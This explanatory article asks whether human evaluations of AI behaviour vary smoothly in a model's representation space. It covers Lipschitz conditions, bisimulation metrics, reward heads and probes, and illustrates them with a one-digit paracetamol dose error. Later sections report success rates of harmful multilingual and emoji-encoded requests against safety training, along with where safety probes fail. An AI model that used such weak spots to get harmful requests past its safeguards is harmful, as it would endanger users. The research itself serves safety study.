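# Is the value of AI behaviour smooth in representation space?

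## What does it mean for value to be smooth in representation space?

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text and then use to answer questions, write code or act as an agent. Internally, it turns each request and response into a list of numbers, called its representation. The representation space is the set of all these lists at a stated point in the computation, together with a way of measuring the distance between any two of them. "Value" here means people's evaluation of what the model does, such as approving or rejecting an answer or giving it a score. Value is smooth in representation space if behaviours with close representations receive close evaluations.

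The question matters in practice because people can read only a small sample of what a model writes. Any conclusion about the rest assumes that unread behaviour is roughly as good or bad as people judged similar behaviour to be. Smoothness is a testable version of that assumption.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. One response gives the limit as 4 grams in 24 hours. A second response differs by one character and gives the limit as 14 grams, a dose that can cause fatal liver damage. A pharmacist would approve the first and reject the second. Whether value is smooth around this request depends on how far apart the two responses are in the model's representation space.

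### From text to a vector

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "grams" can contain information about the number before it and the drug in the request. The same text therefore has a different representation at each layer, so a claim about smoothness has to specify the layer. To get one vector for a whole response, researchers usually take the last token's vector, which can contain information from all earlier tokens, or average the vectors of all tokens.

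Two measures of distance are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions. The two measures rank pairs of vectors in the same order when all vectors have length one, but otherwise the rankings can differ.

The choice of similarity measure matters more for some models than for others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen measures on nineteen encoders (models that turn a text into a vector), using seven datasets that record how similar pairs of sentences are in meaning. The best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation on the ten encoders that spread their vectors evenly over many directions, but by 0.055 on the nine whose variance is concentrated in a few directions. Almost all the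 plain language models were in the second group, so the choice matters for the kind of model at issue here. However, the datasets recorded similarity of meaning, and the paracetamol answers are very similar in meaning by most standards.

### Three ways to define smoothness

Write v(a) for the human evaluation of a behaviour a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d(a, b) for the distance between the representations of a and b. The Lipschitz condition requires a number L such that, for every pair,

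|v(a) − v(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b).

The smallest L that works is called the Lipschitz constant. It equals the largest ratio of difference in evaluation to distance in representation. If people score the two paracetamol answers 1 and 0, and the answers lie 0.5 apart, then L is at least 2. Knowing the constant would be very useful, because it would put limits on the scores of responses nobody has read. If L = 2 and people score one response at 0.9, every response within a distance of 0.2 must score at least 0.5.

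In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) distinguish a uniform version of the condition, with one L for the whole space, from a local version, in which each point has an L for its own neighbourhood. The local version is easier to satisfy. Evaluations may change slowly among answers about gardening and very fast among answers about drug doses, in which case an L measured on the gardening answers can't be relied on for the answers about drug doses.

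If the evaluation is a plain label, approved or disapproved, the constant is one divided by the distance between the closest two points with opposite labels, so a single pair sets it for the whole space. Under this condition, a two-valued label also cannot change along an unbroken path of points. Le Lan and colleagues prove the analogous fact for an agent that picks from a discrete set of actions. If its choice is a continuous function of its state and the states form one connected space, it picks the same action everywhere. Actual texts have gaps between them, so labels can satisfy the condition, provided that some minimum distance separates approved responses from disapproved ones.

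The Hölder condition is weaker. It replaces the distance by a power of the distance:

|v(a) − v(b)| ≤ C · d(a, b)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

When α = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition again. When α = 1/2 and C = 1, the evaluations of two behaviours 0.01 apart may differ by up to 0.1, whereas a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow a difference of only 0.01. Evaluations can change very steeply over short distances, but they cannot jump, because the permitted difference shrinks to zero as the distance does.

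A looser definition comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The cluster assumption is that examples in the same dense cluster are likely to share a label, or equivalently that the boundary between labels runs through regions where data are sparse. It allows exceptions within a cluster, and it doesn't constrain pairs of examples on opposite sides of a gap, even a narrow one.

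Neither the cluster assumption nor the Lipschitz condition implies the other. If the tone of a dense mass of responses shifts gradually from courteous to rude, and human scores fall gradually from 0.8 to 0.2, the Lipschitz constant is small. But any cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable runs through the middle of the mass, which violates the cluster assumption. If instead there are two tight clusters, one approved and one rejected, with a thin gap between them, the cluster assumption holds but the Lipschitz constant is large. The cluster assumption is often enough for copying labels to neighbouring responses, but a guarantee about every response in a region requires the Lipschitz condition or something close to it.

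### Smooth for which function, in which space, under which metric?

Knowing only that some L exists tells us almost nothing, because any finite set of behaviours with distinct representations has one, which is the largest ratio over all pairs. We should also expect representations to be distinct. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard architectures and training, two different prompts receive different last-token vectors with probability one. They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided.

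Distinct vectors can still be very close. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. If people had given opposite labels to the closest pair, the Lipschitz constant L would have been at least 1,000 at the first layer, about 8 at the middle and about 1.6 at the last. This doesn't show that the last layer is 600 times smoother, since the distances between prompts in general may also grow with depth. How informative L is depends on its size relative to the distances that actually occur. If L is 2 and a typical unread response lies 0.1 from the nearest one that people have judged, its evaluation is known to within 0.2. If the typical distance is 5, the condition allows a difference of 10, which doesn't restrict evaluations on a scale from 0 to 1.

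The choice of metric alone can determine whether value is smooth. Le Lan and colleagues describe the two extremes. Any bounded function is Lipschitz under the identity metric, which puts every point at distance 1 from every other, while only constant functions are Lipschitz under the trivial metric, which puts all points at distance 0. Every useful metric lies between these two.

A model's outputs do not determine which metric is the right one. To score each possible next word, the model multiplies its last vector, coordinate by coordinate, with a vector for that word and adds up the results. If we multiply one coordinate of the last vector by ten and divide the same coordinate of every word vector by ten, all the scores stay the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result, which covers any invertible linear change of coordinates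 with a matching change to the word vectors. These changes can alter distances even though the model behaves identically. If the two paracetamol answers differ only in the stretched coordinate, they are now ten times as far apart, and the ratio between them is a tenth of what it was.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common quantities by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear change preserves a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates, if the weights change with it. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and even rescaling changes distances. They conclude that a quantity which changes while the model's function stays fixed is a property of one way of writing the model down, not of the model. How much this restricts claims about geometry depends on the part of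 the network. The vectors that attention layers use internally to match positions with each other allow very general changes of coordinates, so Yao and colleagues rule out claims about fixed angles or distances there. These particular changes do not affect the main vectors, which pass from layer to layer. A Lipschitz constant for the main vectors can therefore be meaningful, but a report of it has to name the evaluation, the layer and the metric.

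### Spaces in which value is smooth by construction

We can easily make value perfectly smooth by representing each behaviour as its evaluation, a single number, and defining distance as the difference between two such numbers. Then L = 1, however behaviours are evaluated. This space is useless in practice because building it requires the human verdict on every behaviour in advance.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has more interesting versions. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of an action in a state is the expected sum of rewards from then on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. (In this field "value" always means expected reward, which may have nothing to do with human approval.) One can define the distance between two states as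 the largest difference, over all actions, between an action's value in one state and its value in the other. Value is then Lipschitz with constant 1 by definition, which is circular in the same way as before.

Bisimulation metrics avoid needing the values first. Two states are close under such a metric if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to next states that are themselves close:

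d(s, t) = the maximum over actions of [difference in reward + γ · W(next states from s, next states from t)].

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the least average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one into the other. Because d is defined in terms of itself, one solves for it by starting from zero distances and substituting repeatedly. Le Lan and colleagues state that optimal value is Lipschitz with constant 1 under the solution, meaning that the values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. This follows by induction on the number of steps remaining. The property holds trivially when no steps remain. If it holds for the possible next states, then the expected values after one step differ by at most W, so the values of s and t differ by at most the difference in reward plus γW, which is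 at most d(s, t).

Even these metrics work for some functions and not for others. Le Lan and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 200 states each, kept the true values for a subset of the states, and estimated the rest from the nearest known state under each of six metrics. Lax bisimulation, which counts two states as close when every action in one has some counterpart in the other, gave the best estimates of how good a state is. It failed to estimate how good a particular action is in a state, because the counterpart may be a different action. Both tests used the same environments and distances.

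Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, extended the idea from states to whole tasks. Optimal value is Lipschitz in their task metric with constant 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. They say the guarantee holds because they choose the space to satisfy the condition. They also note that a Lipschitz guarantee on test error helps only when the problem space is Lipschitz, which it often is not in reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bounds differences in value by a revised metric, and uses bisimulation as a training loss to shape the representation.

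Pretraining instead shapes a language model's own space by adjusting the model to predict the next token. That objective includes no human verdicts on behaviour and no penalty for putting an approved response next to a rejected one. The difference between 4 and 14 grams affects distances in the space only as far as it helps with prediction.

The closest attempt to import the construction, a bisimulation-style distance for agents built on language models, required substantial additions. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) had no human feedback or correct answers to supply rewards. They therefore replaced the difference in reward with a test of logical agreement between two actions, scoring 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict, and 0.5 otherwise. They also trained a network on top of a ready-made text embedding,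 using pairs of independent runs of the agent, instead of using the embedding's distances directly. The result predicts how far two runs will diverge in meaning, but two runs can agree entirely on something people would reject.

*Breaking the Grid* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with very many possible actions, explicitly assumes smoothness, meaning that actions close in an embedding have similar value. It supports this with the example of a delivery, where a shift of five minutes or 100 metres hardly changes the cost. That is convincing for deliveries, but one extra digit in a dose or one wrong comparison sign in a program can change the value greatly.

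*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives some theoretical reason to hope that value is smooth. Modell and colleagues argue that a model may represent a feature along a curved surface, and that cosine similarity may then encode the shortest path along that surface. They checked the theory's assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and on the activations of large language models. If they are right, distance in representation space tracks how closely related concepts are. That would support smoothness where people evaluate related things alike, but not for the paracetamol answers, which are closely related and deserve opposite verdicts.

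### Three functions on the same space

Much confusion about smoothness comes from conflating the human evaluation, the score that a trained reward model or probe assigns, and the model's own next output. All three are functions of the same text, but the score and the output are by design much smoother than the human evaluation has to be.

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score responses. In the common design, the model computes a vector for the request and response together, and a linear head (one weight per coordinate) turns the vector into a score. Developers train the model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's representations to predict a label such as "harmful". Training a probe doesn't change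 the model it reads from, but training a reward model normally changes the layers beneath the head, so its representation space differs from that of the language model it started as. Smoothness in one space therefore does not establish smoothness in the other.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe a structure that language models and reward models share. The network produces a vector h. In a language model, a matrix turns h into scores for each possible next token. In a reward model, a reward head u turns the same kind of vector into a reward, the inner product of u and h. The rewards of two responses therefore differ by at most the length of u times the Euclidean distance between their vectors. This makes the reward Lipschitz in the last layer whatever people think of the responses, so the smoothness of a reward model's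 scores is no evidence about human evaluation. The bound also makes errors unavoidable when people's scores for two close responses differ by more than it allows. If people's scores differ by 1 and the head can only produce a difference of 0.2, the errors on the two responses add up to at least 0.8, however long training continues.

A single number for the human evaluation may not exist. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which many annotators' pooled judgements favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two times in three. No assignment of scores fits all three comparisons. Writing v(a) for a single human evaluation therefore assumes either that the group agrees well enough or that there is a rule for settling disagreements, and two reasonable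 rules can give functions of different smoothness.

The model's next-token scores are also smooth in its last vector. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that each score is Lipschitz in that vector, with a constant equal to the length of the longest word vector. In experiments, *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) found that small random changes to the embeddings of mathematics, coding and science prompts produced small changes in the probability that the model gave to its continuation. It also warns that the smoothness assumption may fail for rewards that are arbitrary or discontinuous, and a verdict on a drug dose is close to discontinuous. Smooth token scores do not guarantee a smooth reply either. If the model always outputs the top-scoring token, a tiny shift that swaps the top two candidates can turn a refusal into an answer.

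A model's behaviour also doesn't reliably show what it represents about harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pushing the activations along one direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along another tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, likewise found that the decisions to refuse and to disapprove morally lie along largely separate directions. Mapping where a model refuses therefore doesn't show what it represents as harmful or what people reject.

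### Two ways for distance to mislead

Distance and evaluation can disagree in two ways, only one of which violates smoothness. This violation occurs when two behaviours have close representations but different evaluations, as the paracetamol answers would if the model represented them similarly. It raises the Lipschitz constant, and anyone who applies the verdict on one answer to the other will be wrong. In the extreme case, which researchers call a feature collision, the two representations are nearly identical.

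Two behaviours may also have distant representations and the same evaluation. For example, the representations of the correct dose in English and in Finnish might lie far apart, though people would approve both answers. The Lipschitz condition allows this because it only limits how much evaluations may differ. But someone then has to check the Finnish answer separately, since approval of the English one gives no assurance about it.

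A two-sided condition, which mathematicians call bi-Lipschitz, would rule out both. It requires the difference in value to be at most one fixed multiple of the distance and at least another. *Breaking the Grid* mentions it as an aim for learned embeddings. The lower bound is too strong for a language model, because any two responses with equal evaluations would need identical representations, which would then carry no information about a response except how much people like it. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely get different representations.

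Fixing the first problem can also make the second worse. Stretching a space until every rejected response is far from the approved ones lowers the Lipschitz constant, but it may also push approved responses away from each other. The identity metric is the extreme case. Under it, every evaluation on a scale from 0 to 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but no response is near any other, so a verdict on one gives no information about another.

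## How is smoothness measured, and what do direct tests find?

Measuring smoothness requires people's judgements of a set of behaviours, the model's representation of each behaviour, and a statistic that relates the two. The choice of statistic matters because the same space can look smooth for a typical pair of neighbours and very rough for the worst pair. Most existing tests are indirect, measuring whether distances inside a model match the similarity that people see, or whether that similarity predicts people's moral ratings. Few tests start from human verdicts on a language model's own responses.

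### Three statistics and a worked example

Suppose six responses lie along a line in representation space, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.1 and 4, and people score them 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.75. Only the response at 3.1 is bad, and it lies very close to a good one. The simplest statistic is the share of responses whose nearest neighbour has a different label. With a cut at 0.5, the example looks like this:

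| Position | Evaluation | Label | Nearest neighbour | Same label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | approved | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0.8 | approved | 0 or 2 | yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | approved | 1 or 3 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | approved | 3.1 | no |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | rejected | 3 | no |
| 4 | 0.75 | approved | 3.1 | no |

Three of the six responses differ in value from their nearest neighbour, although only one response is bad. The response at 4 is one of the three because the bad response is 0.9 away, while the good one at 3 is 1 away. If we instead compare each response with the majority of its three nearest neighbours, only one of the six differs.

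The share also needs a baseline. With five approved responses and one rejected, a random partner would have a different label a third of the time, so a share of one half is worse than chance here. In a more realistic sample, people might approve 95% of responses. Random partners would then have different labels 9.5% of the time, so a measured share of 5% would be much weaker evidence of smoothness than it sounds.

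Pairwise Lipschitz ratios are computed from the scores themselves. Between neighbours along the line, the ratios are 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 7 and about 0.72, so the median is 0.1 and the maximum is 7. Across all fifteen pairs, the median falls to 0.05 and the maximum is still 7.

The maximum is the Lipschitz constant of the sample. Without the response at 3.1, the maximum would have been 0.1, seventy times smaller. A measured maximum is thus a lower bound on the constant for everything the model could write. A larger random sample can raise it but can't turn it into an upper bound. The median is much more stable and describes the usual case, but it can miss a dangerous exception like the response at 3.1, so a study needs to report both.

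Graph roughness summarises a whole neighbourhood structure in one number. *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs* (2020) gives a recipe for the graph. One computes the similarity of every pair of items at a chosen layer, keeps each item's links to its k nearest neighbours, and links two items if either is among the other's nearest. The roughness is then

R = the sum over links of w(a, b) · (v(a) − v(b))²,

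where w(a, b) is the weight of the link, usually the similarity. For class labels, R is zero exactly when no link joins items from different classes. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) uses the same quantity in matrix form, vᵀ(D − A)v, where A holds the weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each item's total weight. (These papers call the quantity "smoothness" or "label variation", though a larger value means a rougher function.)

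The worked example has five links between neighbours along the line. If each link has a weight of 1 and the labels are 1 and 0, two links join different labels, so R is 2 out of a possible 5, or 40%. The percentage rises to 54% if the weight is e^(−distance), and to 79% if it is one divided by the distance. The responses and verdicts are the same in all three cases, and only the importance given to very close pairs differs.

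Comparisons between layers need normalisation too, because the weights can differ a lot from layer to layer. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) divides R by 2MCk, for M examples in each of C classes. This is an upper bound when weights are at most 1, because there are at most MCk links and a link between two classes counts once for each class. Lipschitz ratios also depend on scale, and one remedy is to divide distances by the typical distance at that layer before computing them. The nearest-neighbour share doesn't need this, because stretching the whole space evenly doesn't change each point's neighbours.

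All three graph papers study classifiers, and their labels are the classes the networks learned to predict. According to *Laplacian Networks*, roughness should fall with depth and come close to zero at the last layer. This is unsurprising, since training pushes the classes apart. The same measures can be applied to human approval of a language model's responses, but the encouraging results do not carry over because approval is a different kind of label.

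### Disagreement among raters

People disagree about the same response, and their disagreement appears as roughness in all of these statistics. Suppose each response gets one rater, and each rater departs from the majority view with probability 10%, independently of the others. Two responses that most people would label alike then receive different labels with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, even if their representations are identical, so a measured share of 18% would be compatible with perfect smoothness. If each label is instead the majority vote of three raters, the error rate falls to 2.8% and the share of differing labels expected under perfect smoothness falls to about 5.4%.

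Noise in the scores affects Lipschitz ratios more as the distance between responses shrinks. If individual scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a study averages 20 of them, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from noise alone. That adds roughly 0.08 to the ratio for two responses at distance 1, but roughly 8 at distance 0.01. The largest ratio in a dataset may therefore come from two nearly identical responses that raters happened to score differently. A gap of 0.7, like the one in the worked example, would be about nine times the noise, so noise alone would be unlikely to explain it. Studies can reduce the noise for close pairs by using more raters and having the same raters score both responses.

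Psychologists have a standard way to correct correlations for noise in averaged ratings. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) repeatedly split the ratings for each pair of images into random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. They then divided the correlation between data and model by the square root of the product of the data's reliability and the reliability of the model's predictions. If the raw correlation is 0.6, the data's reliability is 0.64 and the predictions are perfectly reliable, the corrected correlation is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This method works for an overall correlation, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular close pair differs because of its content or its raters.

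Not all disagreement among raters is noise. A response that everyone finds mediocre and a response that half the raters love and half reject can both average 0.5. Almost nobody would treat the two alike, but the difference in their average evaluations is zero, so the pair looks perfectly smooth.

### The layer, the tokens and the comparison set

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, show that whether translations, such as the English and Finnish paracetamol answers, lie close together depends on the layer. They gave models the same queries in several languages and grouped the resulting vectors in two ways, by language and by query. For each grouping they computed the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

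silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and falls below 0 for items closer to another group than to their own. Grouping by language scored high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, while grouping by query showed the opposite pattern. So a question lies close to its translations in the middle of the network and close to other questions in the same language near either end. Yang and colleagues pick the layer where the query score most exceeds the language score. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all seven models they list, it was between 43% and 68% of the way through the network.

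Organisation by meaning and organisation by human evaluation seem to be related in Llama, though they are different things. In plots of its early and late layers, English and Swahili prompts form separate groups, each with its own boundary between harmful and benign. In the middle layers, harmful prompts from both languages group together, as do benign ones. Such two-dimensional plots distort distances, so I would not rely much on them alone.

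The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's middle layer to tell harmful from benign queries, using only English, Chinese and Korean, and then trained the model to use the classifier's output when responding. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across ten languages fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, 13% of harmful Swahili requests succeeded on one benchmark, compared with 44% to 57% after training with six ordinary methods on the same three languages. When they attached the classifier to Llama's last layer instead, the average was 8.0%, worse than the best ordinary method's 4.4%. Human labels from one language therefore carried over to another much better at a layer where translations lie close together.

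The benefit depends on whether the model has worked out the prompt's meaning by that layer. Attacks written in emoji still succeeded 11% of the time when their meaning took several steps to infer, compared with 3% when it was more obvious. Yang and colleagues tested only queries that are clearly harmful or clearly benign, which leaves out the cases where close neighbours are most likely to deserve different verdicts.

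Measured smoothness also depends on how the token vectors are reduced to one. Suppose two 200-token responses differ only in one token before the last, such as a dose. Before the first layer, no information has passed between tokens, so the average vector moves by only 1/200 of the changed token's shift and the last token's vector doesn't move. If people judge the responses differently, the Lipschitz ratio for the last token's vector is therefore infinite. Later layers can carry the difference forward to the last token, but how much reaches it has to be measured. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes on a prompt's final token missed safety-relevant evidence at earlier positions.

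Balani and Panda's experiment shows how much the choice of examples matters. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless English prompts, then tested the probes on translations into nine languages. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in wording, it still reached 0.997 in English, but only 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the difference. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, but the drop was 0.208 for Telugu and 0.019 for Vietnamese.

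Part of the success on the easy set may have come from surface cues, since prompt length alone scored 0.688 there and 0.534 on the hard set. The best layer also changed between the easy and hard sets, from 13 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3 to 20 in Aya-Expanse-8B. Yang and colleagues' criterion gives layer 19 for the Qwen model. There is no single best layer for measuring smoothness, and researchers who choose a layer using easy examples may pick one where the hard examples overlap.

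Other work on languages with little training data seems to disagree about what goes wrong. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the activations contain the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, but that this distinction fails to trigger refusal. By contrast, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports that harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in these languages than in English, and that this loss of separation correlates strongly with attack success. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that literal and culturally adapted prompts in such a language are closely similar, but that both are only weakly related to the geometry of safety in English.

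These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because a plane can separate two groups that lie very close together. A probe could then score almost perfectly even though the Lipschitz constant is very large. Such separation is easy in high-dimensional spaces. Balani and Panda had 450 prompts and 3,584 coordinates in Qwen, enough for a plane to fit almost any labelling of the training prompts, so only scores on held-out prompts are informative. Even those scores show only that a boundary exists, not how wide the gap around it is.

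### Shepard's law and perceived similarity

One indirect argument for smoothness has two steps: distance in a model tracks the similarity people see, and people evaluate similar things similarly. Research on Shepard's law bears on the first step. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that people extend a property from one thing to another less and less as the distance between them grows in a "psychological space", and that the decline is roughly exponential:

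s(d) = a · e^(−b·d) + c.

The curve is steepest at short distances. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0, similarity falls from 1 to 0.74 over the first 0.1 of distance, but only from 0.22 to 0.17 between distances of 0.5 and 0.6.

Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They used 214,200 existing similarity judgements and collected 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people, who answered questions such as how likely one animal is to have an enzyme that another has. To get distances, they placed the images in a four-dimensional space so that similar images lay close together. The exponential curve correlated with the data at 0.96 after correction for noise. Because the method builds the space from the judgements, a decline with distance is guaranteed, and only the shape of the curve is a finding.

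*Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) removed this circularity by taking distances from 24 image models. Human similarity again fell steeply at first and then flattened. With pairs averaged within 100 distance bins, a Gaussian curve explained 85% of the variance and a straight line explained 68%. Model distances also explained about 87% of the variance in psychological distances, while raw pixel comparisons explained 8%. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave comparable results. The layer mattered again in a companion paper, *Evidence for Shepard’s Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025), where curved fits were reliably better only in the last four hidden layers of the network VGG11.

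The averages don't show that the models placed the most similar pairs too far apart. Two photographs of giraffes, for instance, may lie further from each other than human judgements would suggest. This error doesn't violate smoothness, but it means the fit is worst at short distances, where it matters most to anyone applying the verdict on one case to a similar case.

These tests measure similarity, not approval, and people can judge two things similar but approve of only one. In Marjieh and colleagues' data, similarity judgements correlated with judgements about sharing an enzyme at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. If asking about a hidden property instead of resemblance weakens the link that much, asking about moral or medical approval could weaken it further.

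### Does human-like similarity help a learner predict human values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) study the second step, from similarity to evaluation, in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from the justice category of the ETHICS dataset. The actions include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride and buying a coffee. Twenty people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, social status, popularity, enjoyability and difficulty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 judgements for each of the 1,225 pairs.

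Wynn and colleagues then built similarity matrices for the same actions from 16 embedding models, and asked four versions of GPT to rate similarity directly. They define a model's representational alignment as the rank correlation between its similarities and the human ones. Alignment was low for every model, ranging from 0.06 for Doc2Vec to 0.40 for GPT-4, with the best embedding model at 0.32. Noise in the human ratings can explain only part of this low alignment. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the correction described earlier would raise GPT-4's figure to about 0.44. The close match that Carstensen and colleagues found for images, after averaging within bins, therefore gives little reason to expect one for individual pairs of morally relevant sentences.

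Each matrix served as a kernel, a table of similarities that a learner uses to predict the score of one action from the scores of others. In Gaussian-process regression, which builds in the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs, the prediction for a new action is

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y holds the known ratings, K the similarities among the rated actions, and K* the similarities between those actions and the new one. With two rated actions, equal similarity c between each of them and the new action, similarity p between the two, and variances of 1, this reduces to

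ŷ = c · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p).

Suppose the two old actions are rated 0.9 and 0.6, their similarity to each other is p = 0.5, and the new action's similarity to each of them is c = 0.6. The prediction is then 0.6. If the learner's matrix instead puts c at 0.4, the prediction drops to 0.4. If only p is wrong, at 0.3, the prediction rises to 0.69. Errors in the similarity between old and new actions thus distort the prediction more than equal errors in the similarity among old actions. Wynn and colleagues derive the same result for any number of actions under simplifying assumptions.

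The theory measures error against the prediction of a learner with the human similarity matrix, not against people's actual ratings of the new action, so it assumes that human similarity judgments are a good guide to human values. The simulations that follow don't test this assumption either. Wynn and colleagues ran more than 2,300 of them and found that corrupting the similarity matrix made learners do worse, but they had computed the original matrix from the simulated morality scores, which made value smooth by construction.

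The main test used human ratings. In the learning phase, a learner took 1,000 turns using only 25 of the 50 actions. On each turn it chose from ten of them and received the human score for its choice, plus a little noise. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Wynn and colleagues ran this 100 times per model. For morality, representational alignment correlated with average reward at 0.36 in the learning phase and 0.63 on the unseen actions. As the theory predicted, the correlation on unseen actions was higher when they measured alignment only between seen and unseen actions (0.77) than when they measured it only among seen ones (0.50). Gradually shifting any model's matrix towards the human one also improved its results.

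The pattern held on unseen actions for nine of the ten scales, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, where the correlation was −0.24 and Wynn and colleagues report no significant benefit. They suspect, plausibly, that difficulty varies too much from person to person to fit a shared notion of similarity. Human ratings of the same 50 actions, with the same similarities, can therefore be smooth on one scale and not on another.

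A control experiment used the number of characters in a description as the reward and similarity in length as the kernel. In the learning phase, it worked as intended. The length kernel scored 80 on the length task, against 70 for the human kernel, and 44 on morality, against 80. On unseen actions, the length kernel again scored lower on morality (52 against 71), but it also scored lower on the length task (44 against 48). Wynn and colleagues attribute the length-task result to sensitivity to how the actions were split, and say that in further runs the length kernel usually matched or beat the human kernel. Length is perfectly smooth under a distance based on length, yet the learner failed to generalise it in the reported runs, so a low reward in this set-up can be due to the learner or the split, not only to a lack of smoothness.

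The study gives decent evidence that human similarity judgments predict human values better than most models' similarity does. It makes this comparison in a small choice task called a bandit, and doesn't measure how fast evaluations change over short distances in a model. Its 50 actions include no pairs that differ by one detail but deserve opposite verdicts. People may also have judged two actions similar partly because both were wrong, in which case the kernel already contained some of the evaluation. The task is easy for chat models. When nine of them played it in text, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between alignment and reward fell to 0.1.

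### Moral categories inside language models

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examine the models' own representations in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They start from prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around central cases and judge other cases by how typical they are. For example, stealing a car is a more typical theft than keeping a borrowed pen. A representation space that preserved this structure would keep opposed moral categories apart and place typical cases nearer the centre of their category than marginal ones.

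Li and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that they often failed to distinguish opposed moral categories, or to preserve degrees of typicality within one. The problem persisted in larger models and after later stages of alignment training. This is the most direct evidence against smoothness among the studies here, because if behaviours from opposed categories overlap in representation space, many of them will have close neighbours that people judge the opposite way. The study concerns broad moral categories, though, and a model that kept those well apart could still place two nearly identical answers close together when people judge one good and the other bad.

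Li and colleagues then compared two ways of training on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Standard behavioural training, which rewards the right response, taught the models the intended judgements but left the arrangement of categories largely unchanged and made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Representational similarity optimisation adjusts the representations so that their similarities match the categories in people's judgements, without training on any generated response. It improved explicit judgements less than behavioural training did, but consistently improved robustness across model sizes, benchmarks and types of attack.

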